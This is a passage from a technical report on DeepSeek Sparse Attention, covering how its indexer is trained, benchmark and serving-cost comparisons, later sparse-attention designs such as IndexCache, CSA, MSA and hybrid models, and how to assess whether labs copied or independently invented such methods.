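The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and large when q gives almost no probability to a token that has a substantial share in p. In the password example, p is (0.30, 0.05, 0.50, 0.05, 0.10). The softmax of the index scores 7, 2, 8, 0 and 3 is about (0.267, 0.002, 0.726, 0.0002, 0.005), and the divergence is about 0.58. Training would keep adjusting this indexer even though it already selects the right two tokens. Matching the whole distribution is a stricter goal than picking the best k, but it lets the indexer learn from every token in the text.

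In the second stage, DeepSeek switched the selection on and trained the whole model. The main parameters learned from the usual task of predicting the next token, now with attention to at most 2,048 tokens. The indexer continued to learn only from the KL divergence, which the program now computed over the selected tokens. *DeepSeek-V3.2* gives the same settings as the original report:

| | Dense warm-up | Sparse training |
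|---|---|---|
| What learns | The indexer | The indexer and the rest of the model |
| Main attention | Full | Up to 2,048 selected tokens |
| Learning rate | 10⁻³ | 7.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Steps | 1,000 | 15,000 |
| Texts per step | 16 | 480 |
| Total tokens | 2.1 billion | 943.7 billion |

The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, was about 137 times higher in the warm-up than in sparse training. A high rate suits a network trained from scratch, whereas the rest of the model already worked and needed only small corrections. Sparse training took almost all the compute, since it used about 450 times as many tokens as the warm-up. That is still far less than training a new model requires. GLM-5's training corpus, for example, is about 30 times as large as the one used for sparse training.

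The indexer needs its own training goal because a token is either selected or not. Ordinary training adjusts each parameter according to how a tiny change in it would affect the error in predicting the next word. A tiny change in an indexer score usually leaves the selection unchanged, so the prediction error provides no useful signal for adjusting the indexer.

The second stage has a possible weakness, because the target distribution now covers only the tokens that the indexer has selected. If the indexer leaves out an important token, the target omits it too, and the KL divergence does not directly penalise the omission. To select such tokens, the indexer depends on what it learned in the warm-up and on whatever carries over from other texts. DeepSeek has not reported how often its indexer misses tokens that full attention would have weighted heavily.

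An earlier experiment gave reason to doubt this way of training. Yuan and colleagues had used a KL divergence to train a selector in a model of 3 billion parameters, and its training loss was worse than that of their own design. That selector picked blocks, whereas DSA's indexer picks tokens and first learns from a finished model with full attention. Either difference might explain why DSA does better, but *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* includes no ablation that tests them separately. Yuan and colleagues' objection to adding sparse attention to a finished model applies less directly to DSA, because they were mainly criticising methods that skip retraining, and DeepSeek retrained its model on nearly a trillion tokens.

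### V3.2-Exp against V3.1-Terminus

After this training, DeepSeek put V3.2-Exp through post-training, the stage that teaches a model to reason, use tools and follow instructions. It used the same procedure, algorithm and data as for V3.1-Terminus, with sparse attention switched on throughout. On the model's download page, DeepSeek says it "deliberately aligned" the two training configurations. The comparison of the two models covers 14 benchmarks. The scores are DeepSeek's own, and all are percentages except the Codeforces rating.

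| Benchmark | What it tests | V3.1-Terminus | V3.2-Exp | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 85.0 | 85.0 | 0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 80.7 | 79.9 | −0.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 21.7 | 19.8 | −1.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 74.9 | 74.1 | −0.8 |
| Codeforces | Programming contests | 2046 | 2121 | +75 |
| Aider-Polyglot | Code editing in several languages | 76.1 | 74.5 | −1.6 |
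| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 88.4 | 89.3 | +0.9 |
| HMMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 86.1 | 83.6 | −2.5 |
| BrowseComp | Research on the web | 38.5 | 40.1 | +1.6 |
| BrowseComp-zh | The same in Chinese | 45.0 | 47.9 | +2.9 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 96.8 | 97.1 | +0.3 |
| SWE Verified | Repairing real software | 68.4 | 67.8 | −0.6 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | The same in more programming languages | 57.8 | 57.9 | +0.1 |
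| Terminal-bench | Work at a command line | 36.7 | 37.7 | +1.0 |

V3.2-Exp did better than V3.1-Terminus on seven benchmarks, worse on six and equally well on one. It gained on five of the six tests with tools, but lost on five of the eight without them. DeepSeek attributes the losses on GPQA-Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam and HMMT to the new model's shorter chains of reasoning. It reports that the gap closed with intermediate versions that wrote about as much as V3.1-Terminus, though it did not publish their scores. This explanation may well be right, but it does not cover the smaller losses on the coding tests. The report gives no margins of error, so it is hard to tell which differences of one or two points are real.

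Although V3.2-Exp and V3.1-Terminus had identical post-training, they were not an exact match, because V3.2-Exp had trained on another 946 billion tokens. Although these came from the same mix of long texts as before, the extra training could still have improved the model and hidden a loss from sparse attention. Training V3.1-Terminus on the same tokens with full attention would have made a cleaner comparison, but DeepSeek did not report such a run. The scores do show that the whole conversion, including the extra training, produced a model of about the same standard.

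Most of the benchmarks also do little to test the indexer. A typical MMLU-Pro question is short, and the layer attends to every earlier token until the question and the model's reasoning together exceed 2,048 tokens. The same limitation applies to an early check in which vLLM's developers used a previous version of the weights and reproduced the expected scores on GPQA-Diamond and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

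Tests with long inputs are more informative, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* cites results from outside the company. V3.2-Exp scored four points higher than its predecessor on AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents, and did consistently better on Fiction.liveBench, which asks about long stories. Both tests used questions the model had not seen before. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous answers, the two models had nearly the same rating in November 2025. These results make a large general loss of performance on long inputs unlikely.

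The comparison cannot rule out losses on particular kinds of task, such as those where the answer is spread over more tokens than the layer can select. It also stops at 128K tokens, the longest input either model accepts, so it provides no evidence about the million-token contexts in which later models use the method. DeepSeek wrote that it was pursuing large-scale tests in real use "to uncover potential limitations of the sparse attention architecture". It kept V3.1-Terminus available through a temporary service until mid-October so that others could compare the two models (DeepSeek, 2025).

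On 17 November, seven weeks after the release, DeepSeek disclosed that earlier versions of its demonstration code had arranged the indexer's vectors in the wrong order before adding position information, which could have degraded performance. Poor results from tests that used this code may therefore be due to the error rather than the method itself.

### What DSA saves and what the indexer still costs

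DeepSeek measured the cost of serving V3.2-Exp and V3.1-Terminus on its own clusters of NVIDIA H800 chips, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, and charted the results. *DeepSeek Cuts Inference Costs*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, uses the chart to put the cost per million tokens at a position of 32,000 tokens at about $0.10 for V3.2-Exp and $0.60 for V3.1-Terminus. At 128,000 tokens, the figures were about $0.30 and $2.30. The $2.30 figure must refer to decoding, because DeepSeek's chart for prefill ends at $0.70.

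By these readings, the new model cost a sixth as much to run at 32,000 tokens and just over an eighth as much at 128,000. These costs include the computation that DSA does not change, and DeepSeek's optimised software also contributed to the savings. Each figure is the cost of processing a token at that position in the text. The saving over a whole 128,000-token conversation would be smaller, because DSA can skip little when processing the early tokens.

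DeepSeek cut its prices on the day of the release. According to heise online's *DeepSeek cuts API prices by 50 per cent and introduces V3.2-Exp*, the price of a million input tokens fell from $0.56 to $0.28, and the price of a million output tokens fell to $0.42. The Decoder's *Deepseek slashes API prices by up to 75 percent* reports cuts of 50 to 75%. The cuts are consistent with a real saving, but they are weaker evidence than the measured costs because a company can also lower its prices to win customers.

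More complicated software partly offsets the saving from DSA, and Raschka names this complexity as the method's main tradeoff. The vLLM developers had to store the indexer's keys in a cache separate from the MLA cache and handle the indexer differently in prefill and decoding. The extra cache makes the total cache slightly larger. On the server used in *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026), memory limited decoding to six simultaneous requests at 128K tokens and two at 195K.

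The indexer's own computation becomes noticeable as inputs get longer. Bai and colleagues, of Tsinghua University and Z.ai, converted a 30-billion-parameter model to DSA and timed its prefill. An input of 60,000 tokens took 3.38 seconds and one of 200,000 took 19.5 seconds. The longer input had 3.3 times as many tokens but took 5.8 times as long.

Later papers measured the indexer's share of the work. *Multi-layer Indexer* found that during decoding, scanning the earlier keys was the largest part of a layer's attention work beyond a few tens of thousands of tokens, close to the crossover at 25,000 tokens that the arithmetic above predicts. At 128K tokens, it was about two thirds of that work. *AttentionIndex* (2026) reports that at a million tokens, scoring and selecting took 53% of total prefill time in DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 58% in GLM-5.3, even though both models already include changes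 that reduce the indexer's work. In GLM-5.3, just finding the highest scores took nearly twice as long as the attention that followed.

*Latent Sparse Attention* (2026) tested a single layer of GLM-5.3-Flash on one NVIDIA H200 chip at lengths of up to ten million tokens. At ten million, the indexer accounted for 98% of the prefill time. An indexer that took no time would have made prefill 58 times as fast and decoding 8.9 times as fast. All four papers propose ways to reduce the indexer's computation, so their researchers had a reason to test the lengths at which it needs the most. But DeepSeek acknowledged from the start that this computation grows with the square of the length, and the measurements differ mainly in the lengths they cover.

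## How later sparse attention designs differ

With DSA, every layer scans the whole text before selecting anything, the cache still holds an entry for every token, and the selected tokens are scattered through memory. Most later designs reduce one of these problems and do little about the others, so their reported savings are hard to compare. A large cut in computation may leave memory use unchanged. Some developers also compare their design with full attention, while others compare theirs with DSA, which already needs much less computation.

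### Repeated indexing

Much of the scanning is redundant. Bai and colleagues found that adjacent layers of a DSA model shared 70 to 100% of their selected tokens. Their method, IndexCache, removes the indexer from most layers, which instead reuse the selection from the nearest earlier layer that has one. Each layer still computes its own queries and attention weights, so two layers can draw different information from the same 2,048 tokens.

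The simplest version keeps every second or fourth indexer. Bai and colleagues also tried a greedy search, which needs no retraining. It starts with an indexer in every layer, tries removing each one except the first, and measures how well the model then predicts a fixed set of texts. It drops the indexer whose removal harms the predictions least, then repeats with the rest. For their 47-layer model, a complete search could take 47 × 46 / 2 = 1,081 passes over the texts.

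They tested both versions on the 30-billion-parameter model whose prefill times appear above. The table gives its average scores on five long-input benchmarks and on four tests of general ability and reasoning.

| Indexers kept | How chosen | Long inputs | General and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | – | 50.2 | 74.6 |
| 1/2 | Regular spacing | 47.4 | 74.3 |
| 1/2 | Search | 50.3 | 74.4 |
| 1/4 | Regular spacing | 43.0 | 73.8 |
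| 1/4 | Search | 49.9 | 74.9 |
| 1/8 | Regular spacing | 35.3 | 70.0 |
| 1/8 | Search | 46.1 | 73.7 |

The model scored almost as well as before with three quarters of its indexers removed, provided the ones to keep were chosen by search. When the remaining indexers were regularly spaced instead, the same cut lowered its score on long inputs by a seventh but cost it less than one point on the other tests. This supports the suspicion that ordinary benchmarks barely test an indexer.

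In tests by Bai and colleagues on NVIDIA H100 chips, keeping a quarter of the indexers made prefill for 200,000 tokens 1.82 times as fast as with ordinary DSA, cutting the time from 19.5 to 10.7 seconds. Decoding was 1.48 times as fast, at 86 tokens per second instead of 58. At 10,000 tokens, where there is less to scan, prefill was only 1.27 times as fast.

A model can also learn to share selections. In ordinary DSA, each indexer learns to imitate the attention of its own layer. Bai and colleagues instead trained each remaining indexer on all the layers it serves, using the average of the KL divergences:

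loss = 1/(m + 1) × Σ_j D(p_j‖q)

Here p_j is the attention distribution of layer j, q is the distribution from the shared indexer's scores, and m is the number of layers without an indexer of their own. Each divergence equals Σ p_j log p_j − Σ p_j log q. The first sum does not depend on the indexer, so training changes the indexer exactly as if its target were the average of all the p_j.

Averaging attention weights across layers can produce a poor compromise. Suppose one layer gives three tokens the weights (0.6, 0.4, 0) and the next gives them (0, 0.4, 0.6). The average is (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), so an indexer that could pick only one token would pick the middle one, though neither layer gives it the most weight. Such conflicts should matter less when the indexer can pick 2,048 tokens and the layers overlap so much. After this training, regularly spaced indexers worked about as well as a full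 set. The average long-input score was 51.6 with half the indexers and 50.6 with a quarter, against 51.0 with all of them. When each indexer was trained only on its own layer, the score with half the indexers was 49.8. Most of that drop came from one benchmark, AA-LCR.

Bai and colleagues also applied the search to GLM-5, without retraining it. With a quarter of the indexers, its average score on long inputs fell from 78.4 to 78.0, and both prefill and decoding were at least 1.3 times as fast beyond 100,000 tokens. Within that average, the loss was larger on GraphWalks, in which a model must follow links through a long list of connections. That score fell from 92.7 to 90.3 with the search and to 74.9 with regular spacing.

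Z.ai built the idea into GLM-5.2 under the name IndexShare. According to Raschka, one layer runs an indexer and the next three reuse its selection, with a few exceptions at the start of the network. Z.ai introduced the pattern while still training the model on texts of 128,000 tokens, so the indexers could adapt. The company reports 2.9 times less arithmetic per token with a context of a million tokens. If sharing removed three quarters of the indexing and nothing else, indexing must previously have taken about 87% of all the arithmetic, since 1 − 0.75 × 0.87 is about 1/2.9. Raschka warns against reading the reported reduction as a 2.9-fold speedup, because it estimates computation and excludes the time spent moving the cache.

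IndexPool, which Z.ai added in GLM-5.3-Flash, shortens each scan. IndexPool merges four index keys into one by weighted pooling, according to the company's model page, *GLM-5.3-Flash*. At 1,048,576 tokens, an indexer then scores 262,144 keys. Pooling can hide an important token among unimportant neighbours. For example, if one key would score 8 and the three beside it 0, pooling them with equal weights gives a score of 2, which ranks below a group of four keys that would each score 3. Unequal weights reduce the problem if they favour the important token.

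### Compressing the cache

Sharing a selection saves little memory. GLM-5.2 still needs about 100 gigabytes for a conversation of maximum length. DeepSeek's V4 models instead store fewer entries, using two kinds of layer that *DeepSeek-V4* describes.

Compressed Sparse Attention (CSA) merges every four tokens into one entry and then applies DSA to the entries. Merging is a weighted sum:

C_i = Σ_j S_j ⊙ C_j

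C_j is a vector of 512 numbers computed from token j, S_j is a vector of weights, and ⊙ multiplies them element by element. For each of the 512 elements, a softmax makes the weights across the tokens add up to one, so one number in the entry can come mostly from the first token and another mostly from the third. Each entry draws on eight tokens, its own four and the four before them, so neighbouring entries overlap. The entry serves as both key and value. The layer merges its index keys in the same way.

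Heavily Compressed Attention (HCA) merges every 128 tokens, about a fifth of a page, into one entry and attends to all the entries without using an indexer. An HCA layer thus gets a rough outline of the whole text, while a CSA layer can look up particular passages in more detail. A token cannot use the entry for a group that is still incomplete, so both kinds of layer also keep the last 128 tokens uncompressed. V4 brings back the summaries and the window of recent tokens that DeepSeek had dropped when it moved from Native Sparse Attention to DSA.

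For one layer and a text of 1,048,576 tokens, the counts with V4-Pro's settings are:

| | DSA | CSA | HCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries stored, without the window | 1,048,576 | 262,144 | 8,192 |
| Index keys scanned for a new token | 1,048,576 | 262,144 | 0 |
| Entries read for a new token | 2,048 | 1,024 + 128 | 8,192 + 128 |

V4-Pro stores about 13% as many cache entries as DSA would, averaged over one CSA layer and one HCA layer. Each entry has 512 numbers instead of the 576 in DeepSeek's MLA, and DeepSeek stores the index keys at four bits per number. DeepSeek's claim that V4-Pro needs 10% of V3.2's cache at a million tokens is therefore plausible.

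The same pair of layers reads an average of 4,736 entries per layer, more than twice as many as DSA, so V4-Pro's saving in computation has to come from the scan. The size of that saving depends on how many layers of each kind the model has. V4-Pro has 61 layers, of which the first two use HCA and the rest alternate. Ho, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention*, count 21 CSA and 20 HCA layers in the smaller V4-Flash, so its alternation begins with CSA. If V4-Pro follows the same order, it has 30 CSA and 31 HCA layers.

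Computing one index score in V4-Pro takes 64 heads × 128 numbers × 2 = 16,384 operations. Attending to one entry takes 128 heads × 512 numbers × 4 = 262,144 operations, half to compare the query with the entry and half to include the entry in the weighted average. With a context of 1,048,576 tokens, the work for one new token is roughly as follows, in billions of operations.

| | V4-Pro | The same model with DSA in all 61 layers |
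|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 98 | 98 |
| Scanning index keys | 129 | 1,048 |
| Attending to entries | 77 | 33 |
| Total | 304 | 1,179 |

By this count, V4-Pro needs about 26% of the computation that the same model would need with DSA. DeepSeek reports 27%, with V3.2 as the baseline. The two comparisons differ because V3.2 has fewer active parameters and DeepSeek converts operations at different precisions into eight-bit equivalents, but the close match suggests that the reported saving follows from the design. V3.2 accepts at most 128K tokens, so DeepSeek's comparison at a million tokens is also calculated rather than measured by running both models.

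DeepSeek reports that V4-Flash uses 10% of V3.2's computation and 7% of its cache. Part of that saving comes from activating only 13 billion parameters rather than from the attention design. The cache saving also depends on the baseline. The V4 models' cache is about 2% of the size required by a common form of grouped-query attention, with eight sets of keys and values stored at 16 bits per number.

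With compression, old text is no longer guaranteed to stay in the cache word for word. Once a password on page 37 has left the 128-token window, V4 keeps it only in entries that combine it with neighbouring text. DeepSeek says that the base version of V4-Flash beat the base version of V3.2 on most of DeepSeek's internal benchmarks. That is reassuring about the whole model, but it does not show how much compression alone reduces performance, because V4 also has a new optimizer, different connections between layers and a larger, revised training corpus.

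### Sharing the cache between layers

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that compresses much less but has an even smaller cache. The model drops HCA and merges at most two tokens per cache entry, but most of its layers have no long-range cache of their own.

Its attention method, CSA2, permanently assigns each layer one of three modes. In Full mode, a layer creates entries and index keys and selects among the entries. In Reindex mode, a layer uses an earlier layer's entries and keys but scores them with its own query. In Reuse mode, a layer uses both the entries and the selection from an earlier layer. In every mode, a layer computes its own query for the main attention and keeps its own window of the last 128 tokens.

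| Layers | Tokens per entry | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | – | Window only |
| 3–20 | 2 | Three groups of six: one Full, five Reuse |
| 21–24 | 1 | One Full, three Reuse |
| 25–40 | 1 | Four groups of four: one Reindex, three Reuse |

Only four of the 40 layers create long-range entries. Three of them add half an entry per token and the fourth adds one, for a total of 2.5. DeepSeek stores the 512 numbers of an entry at four bits each, with a one-byte scale for every 16 numbers, so an entry takes 288 bytes. An index key of 128 numbers takes 68 bytes in the slightly more compact four-bit format that DeepSeek uses for keys. The total is 2.5 × (288 + 68) = 890 bytes per token, which matches DeepSeek's reported figure exactly. A million-token conversation would need about 0.93 gigabytes plus the windows, roughly a quarter of what V4-Flash needs.

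The cache that a server keeps on disk or in ordinary memory between calls is about an eighth the size of V4-Flash's, which matters for coding agents because their sessions are mostly idle. DeepSeek no longer keeps the window entries in this cache for long periods. If a user returns after the server has discarded them, the server reruns the last 128 tokens of the saved text to approximate them. Rebuilding them exactly would require rerunning 128 tokens for every layer, because each layer's window depends on the one below. DeepSeek says the approximation barely affects the quality of answers.

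V4.1-Flash also changes how the later layers search. Layer 21 scores the whole text and selects 512 entries for its own use. It also divides the text into blocks of eight entries, gives each block the score of its best entry, and puts the top 2,048 blocks into a pool. The four Reindex layers then choose their own 512 entries from the 16,384 in the pool. DeepSeek calls this the Hierarchical Sparse Indexer. At 1,048,576 tokens, it reduces the index scores computed per new token from 6.8 million to 2.7 million, compared with 5.5 million for V4-Flash. Later layers cannot use an entry that layer 21 leaves out of the pool, even if it would be relevant to them. DeepSeek used the pool during post-training, which gave those layers a chance to adapt.

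According to DeepSeek, the computation needed to generate one token grows by 25% as the context grows from 4,000 to a million tokens. This figure weights operations by precision, so each of the scan's four-bit operations counts as a quarter of a 16-bit one. Without the weighting, the growth is closer to 60%, and at a million tokens the scan takes about 22 billion operations per token, compared with 32 billion for the parameters.

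The four layers in Full mode still scan everything for each new token. Ho and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the Korean university KAIST tried to avoid this by having the model name, in its reasoning, the passage it needs. The serving software then reads only that passage until the model names another. With no extra training, this cut the number of tokens attended to by 45.8% for Google's Gemma-4-31B and 19.6% for Alibaba's Qwen-3.6-27B over 15 long-input tasks. Accuracy fell by 1.4 and 2.1 percentage points, respectively. The team chose tasks that suit the method, and on six others accuracy fell or the models attended to more tokens than usual.

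The last major change in V4.1-Flash is that most input tokens pass through only half of the layers. Ordinarily, a later layer computes its keys and values from the output of the layer before it, so the model has to run every layer on every input token. In V4.1-Flash, the long-range key and value entries for layers 21 to 40 come directly from the output of layer 20, so during prefill the server can stop at layer 20 for all but the end of the prompt. DeepSeek calls the first half a causal encoder and the second half a decoder, and credits an earlier design called YOCO for the idea. The model activates 8 billion parameters per token when processing input and 16 billion when generating output.

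The server would still have to run the decoder over the last 20 × 128 = 2,560 tokens of each prompt to fill the decoder's own windows exactly. In the TraceLab sessions, the median call added only 875 tokens of new input, so on such a call the exact method would use more compute than skipping the decoder saves. DeepSeek runs the decoder on just the last 128 tokens and again accepts an approximation, which DeepSeek imitated during post-training.

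DeepSeek reports that the base model has knowledge, reasoning and coding abilities comparable to V4-Pro's, with a third as many parameters. But DeepSeek also trained it on more tokens, 45 trillion compared with V4-Pro's 33 trillion, and on images as well as text. The result shows that a strong model can work with this small cache, but the differences in training make it unclear whether the sharing itself hurts performance.

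### Selecting whole blocks

MiniMax Sparse Attention (MSA), the method in MiniMax's M3 model, builds on grouped-query attention, where each group of heads fetches its own keys and values. Reading scattered tokens would be especially slow in that design, so MSA selects blocks of 128 neighbouring tokens.

Its indexer scores every token and then gives each block the score of its best token:

M(t,b) = max over s in b of q(t) · k(s) / √d

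t is the current token, b is a block and s is a token in that block. In the earlier example, a group with scores of 8, 0, 0 and 0 gets an 8 instead of the 2 it gets from equal pooling. A single relevant token can therefore cause its whole block to be selected. However, the indexer has to score all the tokens, as in DSA, and the other 127 tokens in the block take up room in the selection.

Each layer reads 16 blocks, or 2,048 tokens, always including the current token's block. Each group of heads selects its own blocks. In the model that *MiniMax Sparse Attention* tests, 64 query heads share four sets of keys and values, so one layer can use four different selections, whereas all heads in a DSA layer share one.

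Blocks also allow a more efficient order of work during prefill. MiniMax's software takes one block at a time and gathers all the tokens that selected it, so many tokens can share a single fetch. The company estimates that this raises the number of operations per byte of memory traffic to about 85, from about 16 when the software takes one token at a time and fetches the blocks it selected.

MiniMax gives formulas for the arithmetic over a text of N tokens:

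full attention: 2 × H × d × N²

MSA: G × d_index × N² + 4 × H × d × N × 2,048

H is the number of query heads, G is the number of groups, and d and d_index are the lengths of the main and index vectors. With 64 heads, four groups and vectors of 128 numbers, MSA needs 28.4 times less arithmetic than full attention at 1,048,576 tokens, which matches the figure MiniMax reports. The scan accounts for 89% of the remaining arithmetic. Because the scan grows with N², as full attention does, the saving cannot exceed 32 times, however long the text.

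The measured gains are smaller than the calculated ones because sorting scores and gathering tokens take time that the formulas leave out. On H800 chips, MiniMax found prefill to be 14.2 times as fast and decoding 7.6 times as fast as full attention with the same heads. These speedups are not directly comparable to IndexCache's 1.82 and 1.48, because MiniMax's baseline is full attention at a million tokens, while IndexCache's is DSA at 200,000.

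To test whether block selection harms a model, MiniMax trained three versions of a 109-billion-parameter model (6 billion active) on 3 trillion tokens each. The first used full attention throughout. The second used MSA after a warm-up of 40 billion tokens. The third used full attention for 2.6 trillion tokens, then switched to MSA. The table shows some of the results.

| Benchmark | Full attention | MSA from the start | Converted to MSA |
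|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 67.0 | 67.2 | 66.8 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 67.7 | 66.6 | 66.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.2 | 77.7 | 73.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 61.0 | 64.0 | 57.9 |
| RULER (retrieval, 8,000 tokens) | 79.8 | 84.2 | 77.2 |
| RULER (retrieval, 32,000 tokens) | 75.0 | 77.5 | 75.7 |
| VideoMME (video) | 41.1 | 45.5 | 39.7 |

This is a cleaner test than DeepSeek's comparison of V3.2-Exp with V3.1-Terminus, because all three versions trained on the same number of tokens. It shows no sign of a general loss from sparse attention. The version with MSA from the start did better than the converted one on every row, which favours introducing sparse attention early. But each version was trained only once, and MiniMax was testing its own method. DeepSeek has also moved towards introducing sparse attention earlier. It added DSA to V3.2 after the main training,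 started V4-Flash with a trillion tokens of full attention, and trained V4.1-Flash with sparse attention from the first token.

After another 140 billion tokens of training on long texts, the converted model scored 72.1 on RULER at 128,000 tokens, against 72.0 for full attention. On HELMET, another set of long-input tasks, it scored 45.9 against 46.5. One RULER subtest involves finding the most common words in a long text, which should be hard when a layer reads only 2,048 tokens. The converted model scored slightly lower on that subtest, 45.0 against 46.4, as expected, but the difference is too small to establish that the limit hurts performance.

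M3 uses MSA in 57 of its 60 layers, according to Tan and colleagues. In those layers, MSA keeps every token's keys and values, plus an index key, so it does not shrink the cache.

Qwen Sparse Attention, used in Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, builds on grouped-query attention like MSA but makes nearly the opposite choices. Tan and colleagues explain that it compresses the index keys into small blocks before scoring them. This makes the scan shorter than MSA's but risks blurring an important key. All groups of heads then share one selection, whereas MSA can make a separate selection for each group. The main keys and values stay uncompressed, unlike in CSA, so the model can still read the exact text of whatever it selects.

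### Sparse layers inside linear hybrids

Replacing a linear hybrid's few full-attention layers with sparse layers reduces the largest remaining source of computation on long inputs. It also helps with DSA's weakness, the computation its indexers need, because a model with fewer sparse layers runs fewer indexers.

In GLM-5.3-Flash, 11 of the 45 layers are sparse and the rest use KDA. Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes* describes the sparse layers as combining MLA and DSA. With IndexPool and an indexer in each sparse layer, the model would score about 2.9 million pooled keys for a new token at a context length of 1,048,576 tokens. A 45-layer model with ordinary DSA in every layer would score 47 million keys.

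Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3-Flash needs 3.0 times less attention computation and 4.4 times less cache than GLM-5.3. To compare models of different sizes, the company divided the computation by the number of heads and layers, and the cache by the number of layers. Most of the cache saving comes from the layout, because storing an entry per token in only 11 of 45 layers reduces the average per layer by a factor of 4.1. Since the ratios leave out the number of layers, they do not measure how much memory or computation the whole model saves. Z.ai found that the model's cache per layer was still slightly larger than those of Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

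Moonshot made a narrower change when it switched the 24 full-attention layers of Kimi K3 to DSA in K3.1 Pro. Raschka describes these layers as gated in both models, meaning that they multiply their attention output by learned factors. With a context of 1,048,576 tokens, each layer now attends to 1/512 as many tokens as before. Total attention work falls by far less, because an indexer still has to find those tokens. Moonshot's change mainly saves computation, since the 24 layers keep their full cache. Z.ai's move from GLM-5.3 to GLM-5.3-Flash saved both computation and memory because it replaced most of the sparse layers with linear ones.

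If an indexer in a hybrid misses an important sentence, the linear layers may still carry some of its meaning, though probably not an exact number or name. Z.ai says that the base version of GLM-5.3-Flash is competitive with GLM-5's on most benchmarks, with fewer than half as many active parameters. But Z.ai trained it on a new corpus of 30 trillion tokens, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the hybrid attention either.

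### The designs side by side

The table describes the long-range part of each design. A dash in the last column means that the sources above give no number.

| Design | Stored | Scanned for a new token | Read | Selection budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA (DeepSeek-V3.2) | One MLA vector and one index key per token, in every layer | All index keys, in every layer | Selected tokens | 2,048 tokens |
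| DSA with IndexShare (GLM-5.2) | One MLA vector per token in every layer; index keys only where there is an indexer | All index keys, in about a quarter of the layers | Selected tokens | 2,048 tokens, shared by four layers |
| DSA with IndexPool (GLM-5.3-Flash) | One MLA vector per token and one index key per four tokens, in 11 of 45 layers | All pooled keys | Selected tokens | – |
| DSA in a hybrid (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | One entry and one index key per token, in 24 of 93 layers | All index keys | Selected tokens | 2,048 tokens |
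| CSA (DeepSeek-V4) | One entry and one index key per four tokens | All index keys | Selected entries and the last 128 tokens | 1,024 entries in Pro, 512 in Flash |
| HCA (DeepSeek-V4) | One entry per 128 tokens | Nothing | All entries and the last 128 tokens | No selection |
| CSA2 (DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) | 2.5 entries and 2.5 index keys per token for the whole model | All index keys in four layers; up to 16,384 in four others | Selected entries and the last 128 tokens | 512 entries |
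| MSA (MiniMax M3) | Keys and values of every token, and one index key per token | All index keys | Selected blocks | 16 blocks of 128 tokens per group of heads |
| Qwen Sparse Attention (Qwen3.8-Flash-Next) | Keys and values of every token, and one index key per small block | All block keys | Selected blocks | – |

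## Copying, adaptation and independent invention

Most of the designs in the table above follow the same plan, with a scan of the earlier text that uses little compute, then attention over the small part that scored highest. DeepSeek had already published DSA when the other companies released their versions, but that does not prove that they all copied it.

Developers can come to use similar methods in several ways. In technique diffusion, one developer adopts another's method. If it also changes the method, for example to suit its own hardware, the result is an adaptation. Two models can also look alike because of common ancestry, meaning their developers took a method from the same third source, such as a university paper. In independent invention, two teams arrive at the same method separately.

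A lab that keeps a method secret can delay copying, but it cannot stop a rival from inventing the same method. Anyone who treats every similar model as a copy will therefore overestimate how much publication helps a method spread. The terms "copied", "adapted" and "independently invented" also fit components better than whole models, since one model may contain a copied attention layer, an adapted optimizer and an original way of choosing experts.

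### What counts as evidence

The adopter's own statement is usually the best evidence. A technical report that names a method and cites its inventors shows that the team knew of the earlier work and acknowledged using it, but not whether the team would have found the method anyway. A missing citation proves much less, because product pages rarely list references and companies like to appear original.

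Matching code is the next kind of evidence, and it is especially convincing if both versions contain the same accidental detail. For example, if another lab's software had contained the indexer mistake in DeepSeek's early demonstration code for V3.2-Exp, the match would have been unlikely to be a coincidence. But two labs can also get matching code from the same public library, and a lab that copies a method may write all the code itself.

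Identical settings are evidence only to the extent that they would be surprising without copying. Their weight depends on the ratio

P(same setting | copied) / P(same setting | developed separately)

For many settings, such as the number of attention heads, this ratio is not far above one. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a 688-billion-parameter model from a South Korean government programme, attributes the choice of 64 heads partly to findings by Moonshot's Kimi team. GLM-5 also has 64 heads, but according to its paper, *GLM-5*, Z.ai made each head a third wider and cut the number of heads by a third to reduce the arithmetic needed for decoding. Without these explanations, an outsider might have assumed that both models arrived at 64 heads in the same way.

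DSA's figure of 2,048 tokens is not very distinctive either. MiniMax's layers read the same number of tokens, and engineers routinely choose powers of two.

The size of the cache entries is more informative. In DeepSeek's version of MLA, each entry has 576 numbers, including 64 for the position key, and the GLM-5 team used the same total. Kimi K3 probably has the same total too, since SGLang's figure of 1.125 KB per token in each layer equals 576 two-byte numbers. Yet K3 has no positional encoding, as Raschka points out, so it has no obvious need for a separate position key. K3's extra 64 numbers look like a leftover from DeepSeek's design, although Moonshot may have found another use for them.

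Resemblance alone is the weakest evidence of copying, because labs that face the same constraints on the same chips are likely to try similar things. In August 2026, SemiAnalysis argued that MLA's extra computation during prefill was a poor fit for agents and that Moonshot would probably replace MLA in a future model. Moonshot could make that change for this reason without imitating anyone. Outsiders can also misread a design. The same SemiAnalysis article groups GLM-5.2's DSA with methods that build on grouped-query attention, but the GLM-5 report describes DSA on top of MLA.

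### Borrowing that the adopter acknowledges

GLM-5 is the clearest case of a method spreading between labs. Its developers write that they "adopt DSA", cite DeepSeek and follow its two training stages, including a warm-up of 1,000 steps. But their highest learning rate in the warm-up was five times DeepSeek's, and they used only 20 billion tokens in the sparse stage, about 2% of DeepSeek's total.

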